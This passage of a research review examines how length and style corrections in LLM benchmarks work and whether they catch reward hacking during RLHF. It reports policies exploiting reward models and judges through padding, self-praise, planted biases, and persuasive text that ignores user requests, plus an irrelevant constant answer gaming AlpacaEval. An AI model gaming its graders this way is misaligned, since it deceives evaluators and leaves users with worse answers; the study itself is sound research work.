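| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The raw rate is closer than the controlled rate to the first set of human judgments in every row, and Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But those judges compared answers of different lengths, while the controlled rate estimates a preference at equal length. The last column is therefore a fairer standard. The controlled rate differs from it by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and the raw rate by 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3.

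The correction does fail in the bottom row. People preferred these answers 59% of the time even when the baseline's were about as long, but the controlled rate was 49%, so the correction removed the whole improvement. In a training run, this could hide the improvement in a policy that has learned to give fuller and better answers.

The human comparison at similar length also has a flaw. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new baseline answers in five length ranges, each 200 words wide, and matched each tested answer with one from the same range. They acknowledge that lengthening or shortening an answer to fit a range may change its quality, so the baseline answers in their method, AdapAlpaca, may differ in quality as well as length.

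Any correction for length has to assume something about how length and quality are related. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that true quality does not depend on length, and their method of subtracting the average reward of answers of similar length is correct only if that holds. For cases where quality does depend on length, they add a setting that removes only part of the length effect.

### Arena-Hard's style control

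Arena-Hard's correction, called style control, covers formatting as well as length. It comes from Chatbot Arena, where LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for human votes. The regression adds four style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄.

Here s is a model's strength, and the four values of z compare the two answers in length, headers, bold type and lists. Each value is the ratio (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the amounts in the two answers, rescaled in the regression so that the coefficients are comparable. The ratio gives a 20-token difference more weight when the answers are short: it is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. For formatting, Li and colleagues use the number of elements per token, whereas LMSYS uses the total number.

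If the baseline's answer contains no bold type, the ratio is 1 whether the tested answer has one bold phrase or fifty. On such prompts, a policy can keep adding bold type during training without changing the correction.

In LMSYS's regression on human votes with all four features included, length had the largest coefficient at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Without length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational, so it cannot separate the effects of length and accuracy when, for example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more accurate.

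Li and colleagues tested style control on Arena-Hard by giving three models different instructions about style. Markdown is notation for headers, bold type and lists.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, raw | Llama 3.1 70B, controlled | Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw | Gemini 1.5 Flash, controlled | GPT-3.5 Turbo, raw | GPT-3.5 Turbo, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 23.1 | 33.2 |
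| Explain in detail | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 18.0 | 30.4 |

Asking Llama for detail raised its uncontrolled score by nine points but gave it no advantage under style control. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores through length or markdown, and none of these instructions raised a controlled score.

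If an instruction changed only the style of the answers, a perfect correction would leave the score unchanged. But asking for detail lowered the controlled scores by 2 to 4 points, and asking for markdown lowered them by 5 to 7. Either the instructions made the answers worse or the correction subtracts too much. Li and colleagues did not have people compare the answers, so the test does not show which. If the correction does subtract too much, a policy's score would fall when its answers got longer without getting worse, and researchers could mistake the drop for overoptimization.

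Arena-Hard estimates its style coefficients from all models together, whereas AlpacaEval fits φ separately for each model. Pooling the models helps when one policy always writes long answers, because the other models' answers provide evidence of how length affects the judge's verdicts. But it assumes that style has the same effect for every model. If the judge favors one policy's lists more than other models' lists, the shared coefficient removes only the average effect, and the rest still raises that policy's score. Adding models can also change the coefficients, so researchers should score all checkpoints in a single regression.

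Version 2 of Arena-Hard can also control for length alone. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which studies how to limit length during reinforcement learning, used this option to rescore existing verdicts. It reports standard and length-controlled scores side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changes the differences between policies.

### WildBench's tie rule

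WildBench corrects for length with a rule rather than an estimate of how much the judge favors long answers. In its pairwise score, WB-Reward, a slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. Lin and colleagues recommend K = 500, but users of the leaderboard can choose another value, including an infinite K, which turns the rule off.

The rule reduces the reward for padding but does not remove it. Suppose an answer would lose slightly to the baseline's answer and earn −0.5 points. If 600 characters of padding turn this into a slight win, the answer earns 0.5 without the rule and 0 with it, so the padding still gains half a point under the rule. If the padding persuades the judge that the answer is much better, the rule does not apply and the answer earns the full point.

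A fixed threshold also affects short and long answers differently. An extra 450 characters can double the length of a short reply without triggering the rule, while an extra 550 may be a small and necessary part of a long program. Arena-Hard instead uses a ratio, which depends on proportional differences in length.

Lin and colleagues tried values of K from 100 to 1,000, as well as infinity, and chose 500 because it agreed best with Chatbot Arena. The published evidence that the rule helps is weak. Across 14 models, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.973 without the rule to 0.976 with it, while the Spearman correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.974. Human votes are also an imperfect standard for choosing K, because voters favor longer answers. A model's average answer length had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with its Chatbot Arena rating.

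As further evidence that WildBench resists length bias, Lin and colleagues point out that Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B ranked 33rd and 5th, although their answers had almost the same average length. This shows that the judge doesn't reward length alone, but comparing checkpoints requires knowing how much a given policy would gain by writing more, which these rankings don't measure. The paper also reports its main WB-Reward results without the rule, so researchers need to report which value of K they used.

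### What each correction leaves in the score

The tie rule needs two answers to compare, so it cannot apply to WB-Score, WildBench's grade for individual answers. MT-Bench's grades have no correction either.

| Score | What it corrects for | Size of the correction | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Length | Estimated for each model | Formatting; length, if nearly all answers are longer than the baseline's |
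| Arena-Hard, style control | Length, headers, bold type, lists | Estimated for all models together | Other formatting, such as emojis; style effects stronger than average |
| WildBench, WB-Reward with K = 500 | Length | Slight wins become ties | Formatting; padding under 500 characters; padding that produces a large win |
| WildBench, WB-Score | Nothing | None | Length and formatting |
| MT-Bench | Nothing | None | Length and formatting |

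None of them covers habits such as flattery or overclaiming.

Policies can also become too brief, and the corrections may then favor them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers and both concise and verbose correct ones. An older model favored verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized verbosity and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

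A policy trained against one of these newer reward models would probably write shorter answers. If the benchmarks' judges still favored longer ones, the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard regressions would raise the policy's score, and WildBench's rule would turn some of the policy's slight losses into ties. These corrections are fair if the policy has only cut padding, but too generous if it has started leaving out things the user needs.

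Researchers using MT-Bench have to check length themselves, most simply by reporting the average answer length at each checkpoint next to the grade. *AdaDPO* gives average lengths for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but only a score for MT-Bench, so readers cannot tell whether a higher MT-Bench grade came with longer answers.

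## What have the benchmarks shown about long runs?

In several recent training runs, the reward kept rising while scores on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench fell. But most teams publish benchmark scores for only one or two checkpoints, so the evidence that quality declines is stronger than the evidence of when the decline starts or how steep it is.

### A higher reward and a lower AlpacaEval score

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, against the public reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. They compared GRPO with their own method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). Between steps 150 and 450, the reward rose from 36.70 to 45.24 with GRPO and from 51.32 to 70.27 with DPPO.

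Qi and colleagues report AlpacaEval scores from step 150 because later checkpoints scored lower despite their higher reward. They take this as a sign of reward hacking. The contradiction between reward and benchmark score is large, because DPPO's reward rose by 19 points after step 150, and on a Bradley-Terry scale a 19-point lead means odds of more than 100 million to one that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The later AlpacaEval scores are not given, so the size of the drop is unknown.

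DPPO limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, whereas PPO and GRPO limit the ratio between its new and old probabilities, typically to between 0.8 and about 1.2. If a rare token goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and the PPO and GRPO limit applies, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. If a common token goes from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and the update goes through, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. With a limit of 0.15, which Qi and colleagues use in some other experiments, DPPO would allow the first change and block the second.

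Both rules compare the policy with the version that generated the current batch of answers, not with the starting model. They make single updates safer but don't stop the policy from drifting far over hundreds of updates. DPPO may make reward hacking start earlier, since its policy had a higher reward at step 150 than GRPO's had at step 450.

The policy also became less varied in one preference-training run. The 20 most likely tokens at each position held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the probability of choosing any other token fell from about 0.6% to 0.1%. Tracking this figure doesn't require a judge. A rise in this figure is weak evidence of hacking by itself, because a policy also becomes more certain as it learns to answer well.

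### Better scores from shorter answers

The results at step 150 show how much the choice of win rate matters:

| Model | Controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.39 | 69.38 | 3,147 |
| After GRPO | 77.05 | 72.20 | 1,756 |
| After DPPO | 80.90 | 79.93 | 2,003 |

GRPO raised the raw win rate by less than 3 points and the length-controlled win rate by nearly 18, while answers became 44% shorter. The starting model's raw rate was 10 points above its controlled rate, so its answers were mostly longer than the baseline's, which raised its raw rate. After GRPO, the raw rate was 5 points below the controlled rate, so answer length was now lowering the raw rate. DPPO's two rates were nearly equal, which suggests that its answers were about as long as the baseline's.

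If we ignore the instruction term, AlpacaEval's regression formula gives a rough estimate of how much the model and length terms changed the raw win rate. On the log-odds scale, GRPO raised the model term by 0.83, but its shorter answers lowered the length term by 0.69, for a net gain of 0.14. DPPO raised the model term by 1.06 and lost 0.50 to shorter answers, for a net gain of 0.56. Nearly half of DPPO's lead over GRPO in the raw win rate therefore came from its answers being longer than GRPO's.

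Neither rate shows whether users would prefer the shorter answers, since that depends on whether GRPO removed only padding or also content people need. The starting model's length-controlled rate may also be too high, because AlpacaEval tends to undercorrect for length when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's. If so, the true gain at equal length was larger than 18 points.

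According to Qi and colleagues, DPPO's result is the best on AlpacaEval's community leaderboard. A 4-billion-parameter model reached it after 150 steps, and further training on the same reward lowered the score.

### Preference training as the last stage

Chang and colleagues trained Amazon's Rufus-Air in eight stages, ordered to try to limit reward hacking. They started with supervised training, followed by reasoning and coding, where the rewards are easy to verify, then instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally preference training. Putting preference training last leaves the policy less time to learn to exploit the preference reward.

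Chang and colleagues ordered the stages by how easily a policy could game each reward rather than by the kind of reward. Instruction following is the fourth stage, even though its reward comes from an LLM judge with a rubric. They saw no serious hacking at that stage and argue that the task was too close to what the policy could already do to leave much room for hacking.

The order of training does not protect what the model learned earlier, because preference training changes the same weights. In trial runs, training on an unfiltered set of prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dialogue dataset, made the model worse at coding and at following instructions. With prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The declines showed up on standard tests in both cases, but someone watching only the reward in the HelpSteer3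 trial would have seen slow progress.

The final run used the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that remained after the team removed examples with empty or broken answers. Its reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, minus a penalty for overlong answers. The penalty applied only to answers with a positive score, which is odd because zero has no special meaning on a Bradley-Terry scale. The preferred answers in the HH-RLHF data average −4.23 on this reward model. Rufus-Air's own answers probably score higher, but any that score below zero avoid the penalty however long they are.

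### Benchmark prompts without the benchmark's judge

Every five steps, Chang and colleagues also scored the policy's answers to the Arena-Hard v2 prompts. They used the Skywork reward model that supplied the training reward, not Arena-Hard's judge.

This diagnostic can show whether gains carry over to prompts unlike those used in training. The HH-RLHF dialogues are simple, and their preferred answers average about 79 tokens. Arena-Hard's prompts are difficult and often technical. If the score rose on the dialogues but fell on Arena-Hard's prompts, the policy would be learning something that works only on its training prompts.

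The reward model's score on held-out prompts cannot show whether the reward model is right. If the model overrates answers that end with an offer of help, a policy that always adds one will score higher on both training and held-out prompts. A rise in the held-out score is therefore no evidence against hacking, though a fall would be a warning.

Chang and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates before and after the stage, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The win rate rose from 83.06% to 89.05% on hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% on creative writing. These gains are similar on the Bradley-Terry scale, at 0.51 and 0.58, although the second is more than twice as large in percentage points.

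These scores show that the stage helped overall, at least by this judge's standard, but not whether iteration 29, the checkpoint that became Rufus-Air, was near the peak. Quality could have peaked at iteration 15 and still ended well above where it started. Running the real judge every five steps would have helped answer this. At Arena-Hard's original price of about $20 per model, it would have cost little compared with training a model of this size.

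Scores on the standard tests mostly stayed level. IFBench, which tests instruction following, rose from 80.0 to 80.7. Scores on the AIME mathematics contest stayed at 90.0 for the 2025 edition and fell from 85.0 to 83.75 for the 2024 edition. Of three search benchmarks, BrowseComp and HLE-Verified hardly changed, but Seal-0, which asks questions on which web searches return conflicting results, fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Chang and colleagues do not attribute that drop to any one stage, but preference training is the only stage between the two measurements. The drop may be noise, since the other two search scores were steady.

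### An untreated run that ended in nonsense

Some of the best evidence on long training comes from the ordinary runs that studies of remedies for reward hacking usually include for comparison. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The reward model correctly predicted about 70% of held-out preferences, close to the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model. The KL penalty was weak, at 0.005 compared with InstructGPT's 0.02.

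They evaluated ten checkpoints on 256 test prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. In the ordinary run, the reward kept increasing while the win rate against the starting model fell. They also ran AlpacaEval and MT-Bench on the final checkpoints with the same judge. For AlpacaEval they used the starting model as the baseline, so a 50% win rate means no change, and the results can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

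| Training | AlpacaEval, controlled | Average length | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 899 | 5.15 | 3.98 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1 | 2,008 | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 3,672 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| LSC | 47.6 | 1,556 | 5.54 | 4.10 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 1,073 | 5.53 | 3.94 |
| Minmax | 67.0 | 1,159 | 5.75 | 4.01 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.81 | 4.31 |

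A win rate of 0.1% means that the answers were useless. When asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace, a policy trained with ordinary PPO wrote of "enchanting architectural mosaics" and celestial gardens. Both benchmarks detected the failure, but it was obvious from reading a few answers, so the result is little evidence of how well they detect a milder decline.

Several remedies failed just as badly. ODIN trains the reward model to score length separately from quality and then uses only the quality score, but the policy trained on that score still wrote the longest answers of all.

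The benchmarks gave conflicting results for LSC, which rescales the reward with the logarithm of a sigmoid. Its raw win rate of 53.8% and its higher MT-Bench grades than the starting model's suggest an improvement, but its length-controlled win rate of 47.6% suggests a slight decline. The average answer had grown by 73%, which probably explains the conflict, because neither the raw win rate nor MT-Bench corrects for length. On the test prompts, LSC's win rate started to fall while its reward was still rising, which a final MT-Bench score alone would not reveal.

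### Limiting the value of a very high score

PAR, short for Preference as Reward, is the method that Fu and colleagues propose. It replaces the reward model's score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of an answer by the starting model to the same prompt. The result is the predicted probability that people would prefer the new answer. Extending a lead from 3 points to 6 therefore earns only 0.045 more, and the policy has little reason to chase extreme scores.

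Fu and colleagues found that the predicted probability tracked the judge's win rate until it reached about 0.8, and became less reliable above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4 points. Most of the reward gain in an ordinary run therefore comes after the reward model's scores have become a poor guide to quality.

Fu and colleagues found that three remedies for reward hacking, PAR, Minmax and WARM, all looked effective after one pass through the data. Minmax, which rescales rewards by the lowest and highest seen so far, was less than 4 points behind PAR on AlpacaEval. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, also had a win rate well above 50%. During a second pass, the win rates of Minmax and WARM fell on the test prompts, while PAR's stayed high.

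In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained four models on HH-RLHF dialogues with GPT-5-nano as the judge, but did not run AlpacaEval or MT-Bench. Two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of answers. They agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of the pairs and with each other on 78%. However, all 200 pairs came from training with PAR, so this comparison does not show whether the judge remains reliable when a policy is hacking its reward.

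### A milder decline

The control runs in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), ended less dramatically. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. In one setting, a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model stood in for human judgment, as in the gold-model experiments, and quality peaked at step 50. In the other, the reward model was trained on real preferences, and several judges compared answers on 128 held-out prompts. Quality in that run peaked at step 80.

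Bukharin and colleagues continued both runs for three times as long, to 150 and 240 steps. The policies often still wrote good answers with small oddities, such as too much formatting. In the first setting, 2.9% of training prompts and 1.3% of test prompts had answers that the trained reward model rated above average for the prompt but the larger model placed far below the starting model's usual range. Average quality can evidently fall well before many answers are terrible, and a benchmark then has to detect a small change spread over many prompts.

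Their remedy, Adv-RM, looks for the reward model's weaknesses before training the policy. A separate model learns to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second one scores very low. This exposed different faults in three leading reward models:

- Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt.
- NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model overlooked gibberish in the middle of a long answer.
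- NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model overrated text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then add about 1,000 such answers to the training comparisons, each as the rejected answer, and retrain the reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. With real preferences, the policy then stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary training. The whole procedure took about three times as much computing.

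The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the improvement because it contains few of the unusual answers that a policy learns to write late in a run. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) combine a broader range of attacks, including typing errors, swapped words and inserted sentences, and penalize the reward model whenever a damaged answer scores higher than the original. They report that this reduces reward hacking in RLHF.

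Adv-RM and PAR mainly keep a policy good for longer. Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM only slightly improved the best quality reached during training, and Fu and colleagues describe PAR's effect on the best checkpoint as limited. A team that stops an ordinary run at the right moment may therefore get most of the benefit without either method. By contrast, the evolving penalties that Baldo and colleagues tested also raised the best checkpoint's score.

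### How long the control runs lasted

Fu and colleagues count progress in training examples, Bukharin and colleagues in steps:

| Untreated run | Length of run | Decline begins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PPO, dialogues | 21,500 examples | About 10,000 | Win rate falls gradually |
| Gemma 2 2B, A2C, dialogues | 21,500 examples | About 15,000 | Win rate falls to 40%; reward collapses too |
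| Gemma 2 9B, PPO, dialogues | 4,300 examples | About 1,500 | Win rate falls to zero; reward collapses too |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PPO, dialogues | 4,300 examples | About 1,600 | Reward and win rate collapse |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO, dialogues | 4,300 examples | About 1,700 | Win rate falls from 68% to 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, PPO, dialogues | 4,300 examples | None seen | Reward and win rate rise slowly |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLOO, gold reward model | 150 steps | After step 50 | Mostly small oddities |
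| Llama 3.1 8B, RLOO, real preferences | 240 steps | After step 80 | Lower scores from the judges |

A2C is an older algorithm related to PPO that does not limit the size of each update. The two larger models started to decline after training on less than 4% of the dialogue dataset's approximately 43,000 examples, so memorizing the prompts cannot explain the decline.

The table doesn't show how many steps are safe. Llama 3.1 8B declined under GRPO but showed no clear hacking under A2C, while Gemma 2 2B failed under A2C and stayed stable under GRPO. Llama's learning rate was also 20 times as high with GRPO as with A2C, which may account for much of the contrast.

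Long runs can also fail in ways other than reward hacking. With Gemma 2 9B, the reward rose for about 1,000 examples while quality did not improve, and then the reward and the win rate both collapsed. A policy that is still exploiting its reward model should not lose reward. PPO and A2C use a value model to predict rewards, and Fu and colleagues trace such collapses to this model learning poorly when rewards become very large.

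Llama's GRPO run is the clearest example of overoptimization here, because the reward rose throughout while the win rate fell by 16 points. With PAR, the win rate still fell, but by less, and ended at about 62%. Ordinary DPO reached about 74% on the same data with a lower reward. For Qwen3-4B-Base under GRPO, PAR did slightly worse than no treatment (81% versus 84%).

### Comparing only the final models

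In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) tested remedies for reward hacking in methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed set of comparisons. They compared final models and did not follow the runs over time.

Rashidinejad and Tian start from the premise that recorded preferences depend partly on chance. If an answer appears in only one comparison, it may win or lose by luck. Training can then make a bad answer more likely, or make a good answer less likely even if the starting model was right to favor it. They prove that DPO and several related methods can suffer from both problems, even when the policy stays close to the starting model.

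The POWER-DL method gives extra weight to preferred answers that the data cover well. It also adjusts the preference labels during training so that pairs with little data behind them soon stop influencing the policy. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on comparisons between its own answers to about 61,000 prompts. SimPO, unlike DPO, does not use the starting model as a reference point.

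| Training | AlpacaEval, controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.4 | 32.4 | 23.0 |
| DPO | 44.2 | 43.6 | 38.4 |
| SimPO | 43.2 | 37.3 | 26.8 |
| POWER-DL | 49.0 | 43.8 | 41.5 |

DPO and SimPO have almost equal length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, but they are nearly 12 points apart on Arena-Hard, where SimPO gained less than 4 points over the starting model. Arena-Hard contains far more coding than AlpacaEval, so SimPO may have improved conversation more than technical work. Its results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, also suggest this, since they were sometimes much worse than the starting model's.

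POWER-DL had the highest controlled win rate in all four settings that Rashidinejad and Tian tried. It also kept or improved the scores on standard tests, with gains of up to 7.0 points on GSM8K and 11.7 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. However, five rival methods had a higher raw win rate in the setting shown above, and in another setting one rival scored 35.8 on Arena-Hard, compared with 34.8 for POWER-DL.

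These comparisons show which final model scored better, but they are weak evidence about reward hacking. Scores from earlier checkpoints would be needed to tell whether a weak model declined from a higher score or never reached one. A model's score on a mathematics test may also fall because the policy forgets skills that the preference data do not exercise, without exploiting any flaw in the reward.

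### Reading the signals together

None of these teams published AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench scores for successive checkpoints of one run. Fu et al. and Bukharin et al. tracked quality over time, but on their own test prompts. None of the five studies above that report training results used WildBench, so they provide no evidence on whether its checklists make a decline easier to see.

The runs show why a single score is not enough. The raw win rate rose in both the LSC run and the GRPO run by Qi and colleagues, but answers grew longer in the first and much shorter in the second, and the controlled win rate moved in opposite directions. Answer length takes almost no effort to record. Standard tests are also easy to run, and a policy cannot improve its score on them by pleasing a judge because they check for right answers.

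In the table below, "up" and "down" describe the change from an earlier checkpoint. The starting model is the easiest checkpoint to compare with, but that comparison can hide a recent decline, since a policy well past its peak may still be better than it was at the start. The explanations are the most likely ones, but they have not been proven.

| Reward | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Length | Standard tests | Likely explanation | Example |
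|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Steady | Steady | Better answers, or a bias that the judge shares with the reward model | Rufus-Air fits in part, but has no controlled rate |
| Up | Slightly up | Up | Shorter | Steady | Less padding; check that answers are still complete | GRPO at step 150, Qi and colleagues (no standard tests) |
| Up | Up | Down | Longer | Steady | Padding, although some of the added text may be useful | LSC, Fu and colleagues (no standard tests) |
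| Up | Flat | Flat | Any | Steady | Hacking that the judge ignores, or a benchmark near its ceiling | Gemma 2 9B with A2C, before its collapse (raw win rate only) |
| Up | Down | Down | Any | Any | Overoptimization | Ordinary PPO, Fu and colleagues |
| Up | Up | Up | Any | Down | Better conversation at the cost of other skills, through hacking or forgetting | SimPO in some settings (no reward curve) |
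| Slowly up | Any | Any | Any | Down | Prompts that the reward model cannot grade reliably | Rufus-Air trial with HelpSteer3 |
| Down | Down | Down | Any | Any | Unstable training rather than hacking | Gemma 2 9B with PPO, late in the run (raw win rate only) |

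## When do the benchmarks miss reward hacking, or reward it?

A benchmark can expose reward hacking only where its judge's errors differ from the reward model's. If both overrate the same feature, training adds more of that feature, and the reward and the benchmark score both rise even if readers would find the answers worse. A rise in both therefore doesn't prove that the answers improved. Shared biases are likely because reward models and judges both learn from human preferences, which favor long answers and, as Zhang and colleagues found, bold type.

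### Two features and two judges

Suppose training can change two features of an answer, its substance and its self-praise (such as a closing line that calls the answer thorough). For readers, each unit of substance adds one point of quality, and each unit of self-praise subtracts half a point. The reward model adds one point for each unit of either. One benchmark judge ignores self-praise, and another adds half a point for each unit of it. The win rates below are against the starting model, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

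| Checkpoint | Substance | Self-praise | Reward | Readers' win rate | Judge that ignores self-praise | Judge that likes self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 71% | 73% | 75% |
| Late | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 51% | 69% | 82% |

By the late checkpoint, readers see almost no improvement over the starting model. The score from the judge that ignores self-praise falls only 4 points where readers would report a fall of 20, and the score from the judge that rewards it rises 7. If a judge gives b points per unit of self-praise, its score changes by −0.2 + 1.3b between the middle and late checkpoints, so the score rises once b exceeds 0.15. A judge can therefore hide the decline even if it rewards self-praise only about a sixth as much as the reward model does.

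In the three-answer example, average quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. The same rule holds for a judge's average score, so the benchmark overstates the rate of change in quality by the covariance between the judge's error and the reward. Adding more prompts averages out random errors, which have no covariance with the reward, but not errors that grow with the reward.

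### Why agreement with Chatbot Arena does not rule this out

The published correlations with Chatbot Arena come from finished models that differ widely in quality, and a judge can rank such models well despite its biases. Suppose the models' quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's error is independent of quality and has a standard deviation of 0.2. The judge's scores then correlate with quality at 1/√(1 + 0.2²), or 0.98, which is as high as the best published figures.

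Suppose that a policy passes its peak, loses 0.3 points of quality and picks up a habit that makes the judge overrate it by a further 0.4 points. The judge then scores the worse checkpoint 0.1 points higher. An error of that size would be unusual among models that nobody had optimized against a similar judge. It is much more likely in a training run, because training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates, and a judge similar to the reward model will overrate much of it too.

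### A planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a reward so that they would know exactly what the policy was exploiting. A language model graded each answer against a rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise of itself, or a particular format. The grade without the bonus served as the measure of quality. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with one planted bias per run, and the policy learned to exploit it in six of the eight runs. The table shows the instruction-following runs in which hacking appeared:

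| Training | Instruction-following test | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The policy that learned to praise itself scored nearly ten points lower on instruction following than the one without a planted bias, but two points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favored some of the hacks.

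The evidence for that explanation is weak. On health questions, the policy that learned self-praise fell from 10.3 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard, so the judge did not reward the habit consistently. All the Arena-Hard scores are also so low that they could not fall much further. Whatever the reason, an Arena-Hard score stayed level while the policy became much worse at the task it was being trained on.

Policies tend to find biases toward features of good answers before other biases. Early in the instruction-following runs, answers with the favored words were slightly more likely to be good than answers without them, and the policy began exploiting that bias around step 116. Answers containing self-praise tended to be worse, and the policy didn't exploit the bias toward self-praise until about step 478. A separate judge may well have learned to favor the same features of good answers, which would make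 the earliest hacks the hardest for a benchmark to expose.

### High scores for answers that ignore the request

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which every score rose while the answers became useless. The researchers treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 grades. They then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold-standard judge grade the checkpoints.

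When the smaller judges graded without reasoning first, the training reward climbed toward 9 while the gold-standard grade peaked and fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics from the gold-standard judge prevented it. When the smaller judges reasoned before grading, the gold-standard grade kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

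Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of these apparently successful policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned to write text that persuades a judge to give a high grade, and rewording the judge's instructions to target this trick did not stop it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard v2, which has different prompts and compares answers in pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6 on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek's R1 at 89.2, but only 39.1 on hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, close to the 92.4 and 86.8 of OpenAI's o3. That policy's scores include style control, which does not adjust for this kind of persuasion. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) had reported that giving the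 same irrelevant answer to every question reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which may partly explain why one policy could exploit both. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so the outcome is not inevitable. Reading a few answers would have revealed the failure immediately.

Testing the training judges on ordinary answers did not predict reward hacking either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the gold-standard grade collapsed in runs with the larger judge and rose in runs with the smaller one.

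The smaller judge was trained on both the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and its grades. A version trained only on the grades agreed with the gold standard almost as well, at 85.1, but gold-standard scores fell for the policies trained with it. A likely explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold standard also acquires its weaknesses, so the same text exploits both. If so, a benchmark detects less reward hacking when its judge is more similar to the one used in training.

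### The small model that beat a large one

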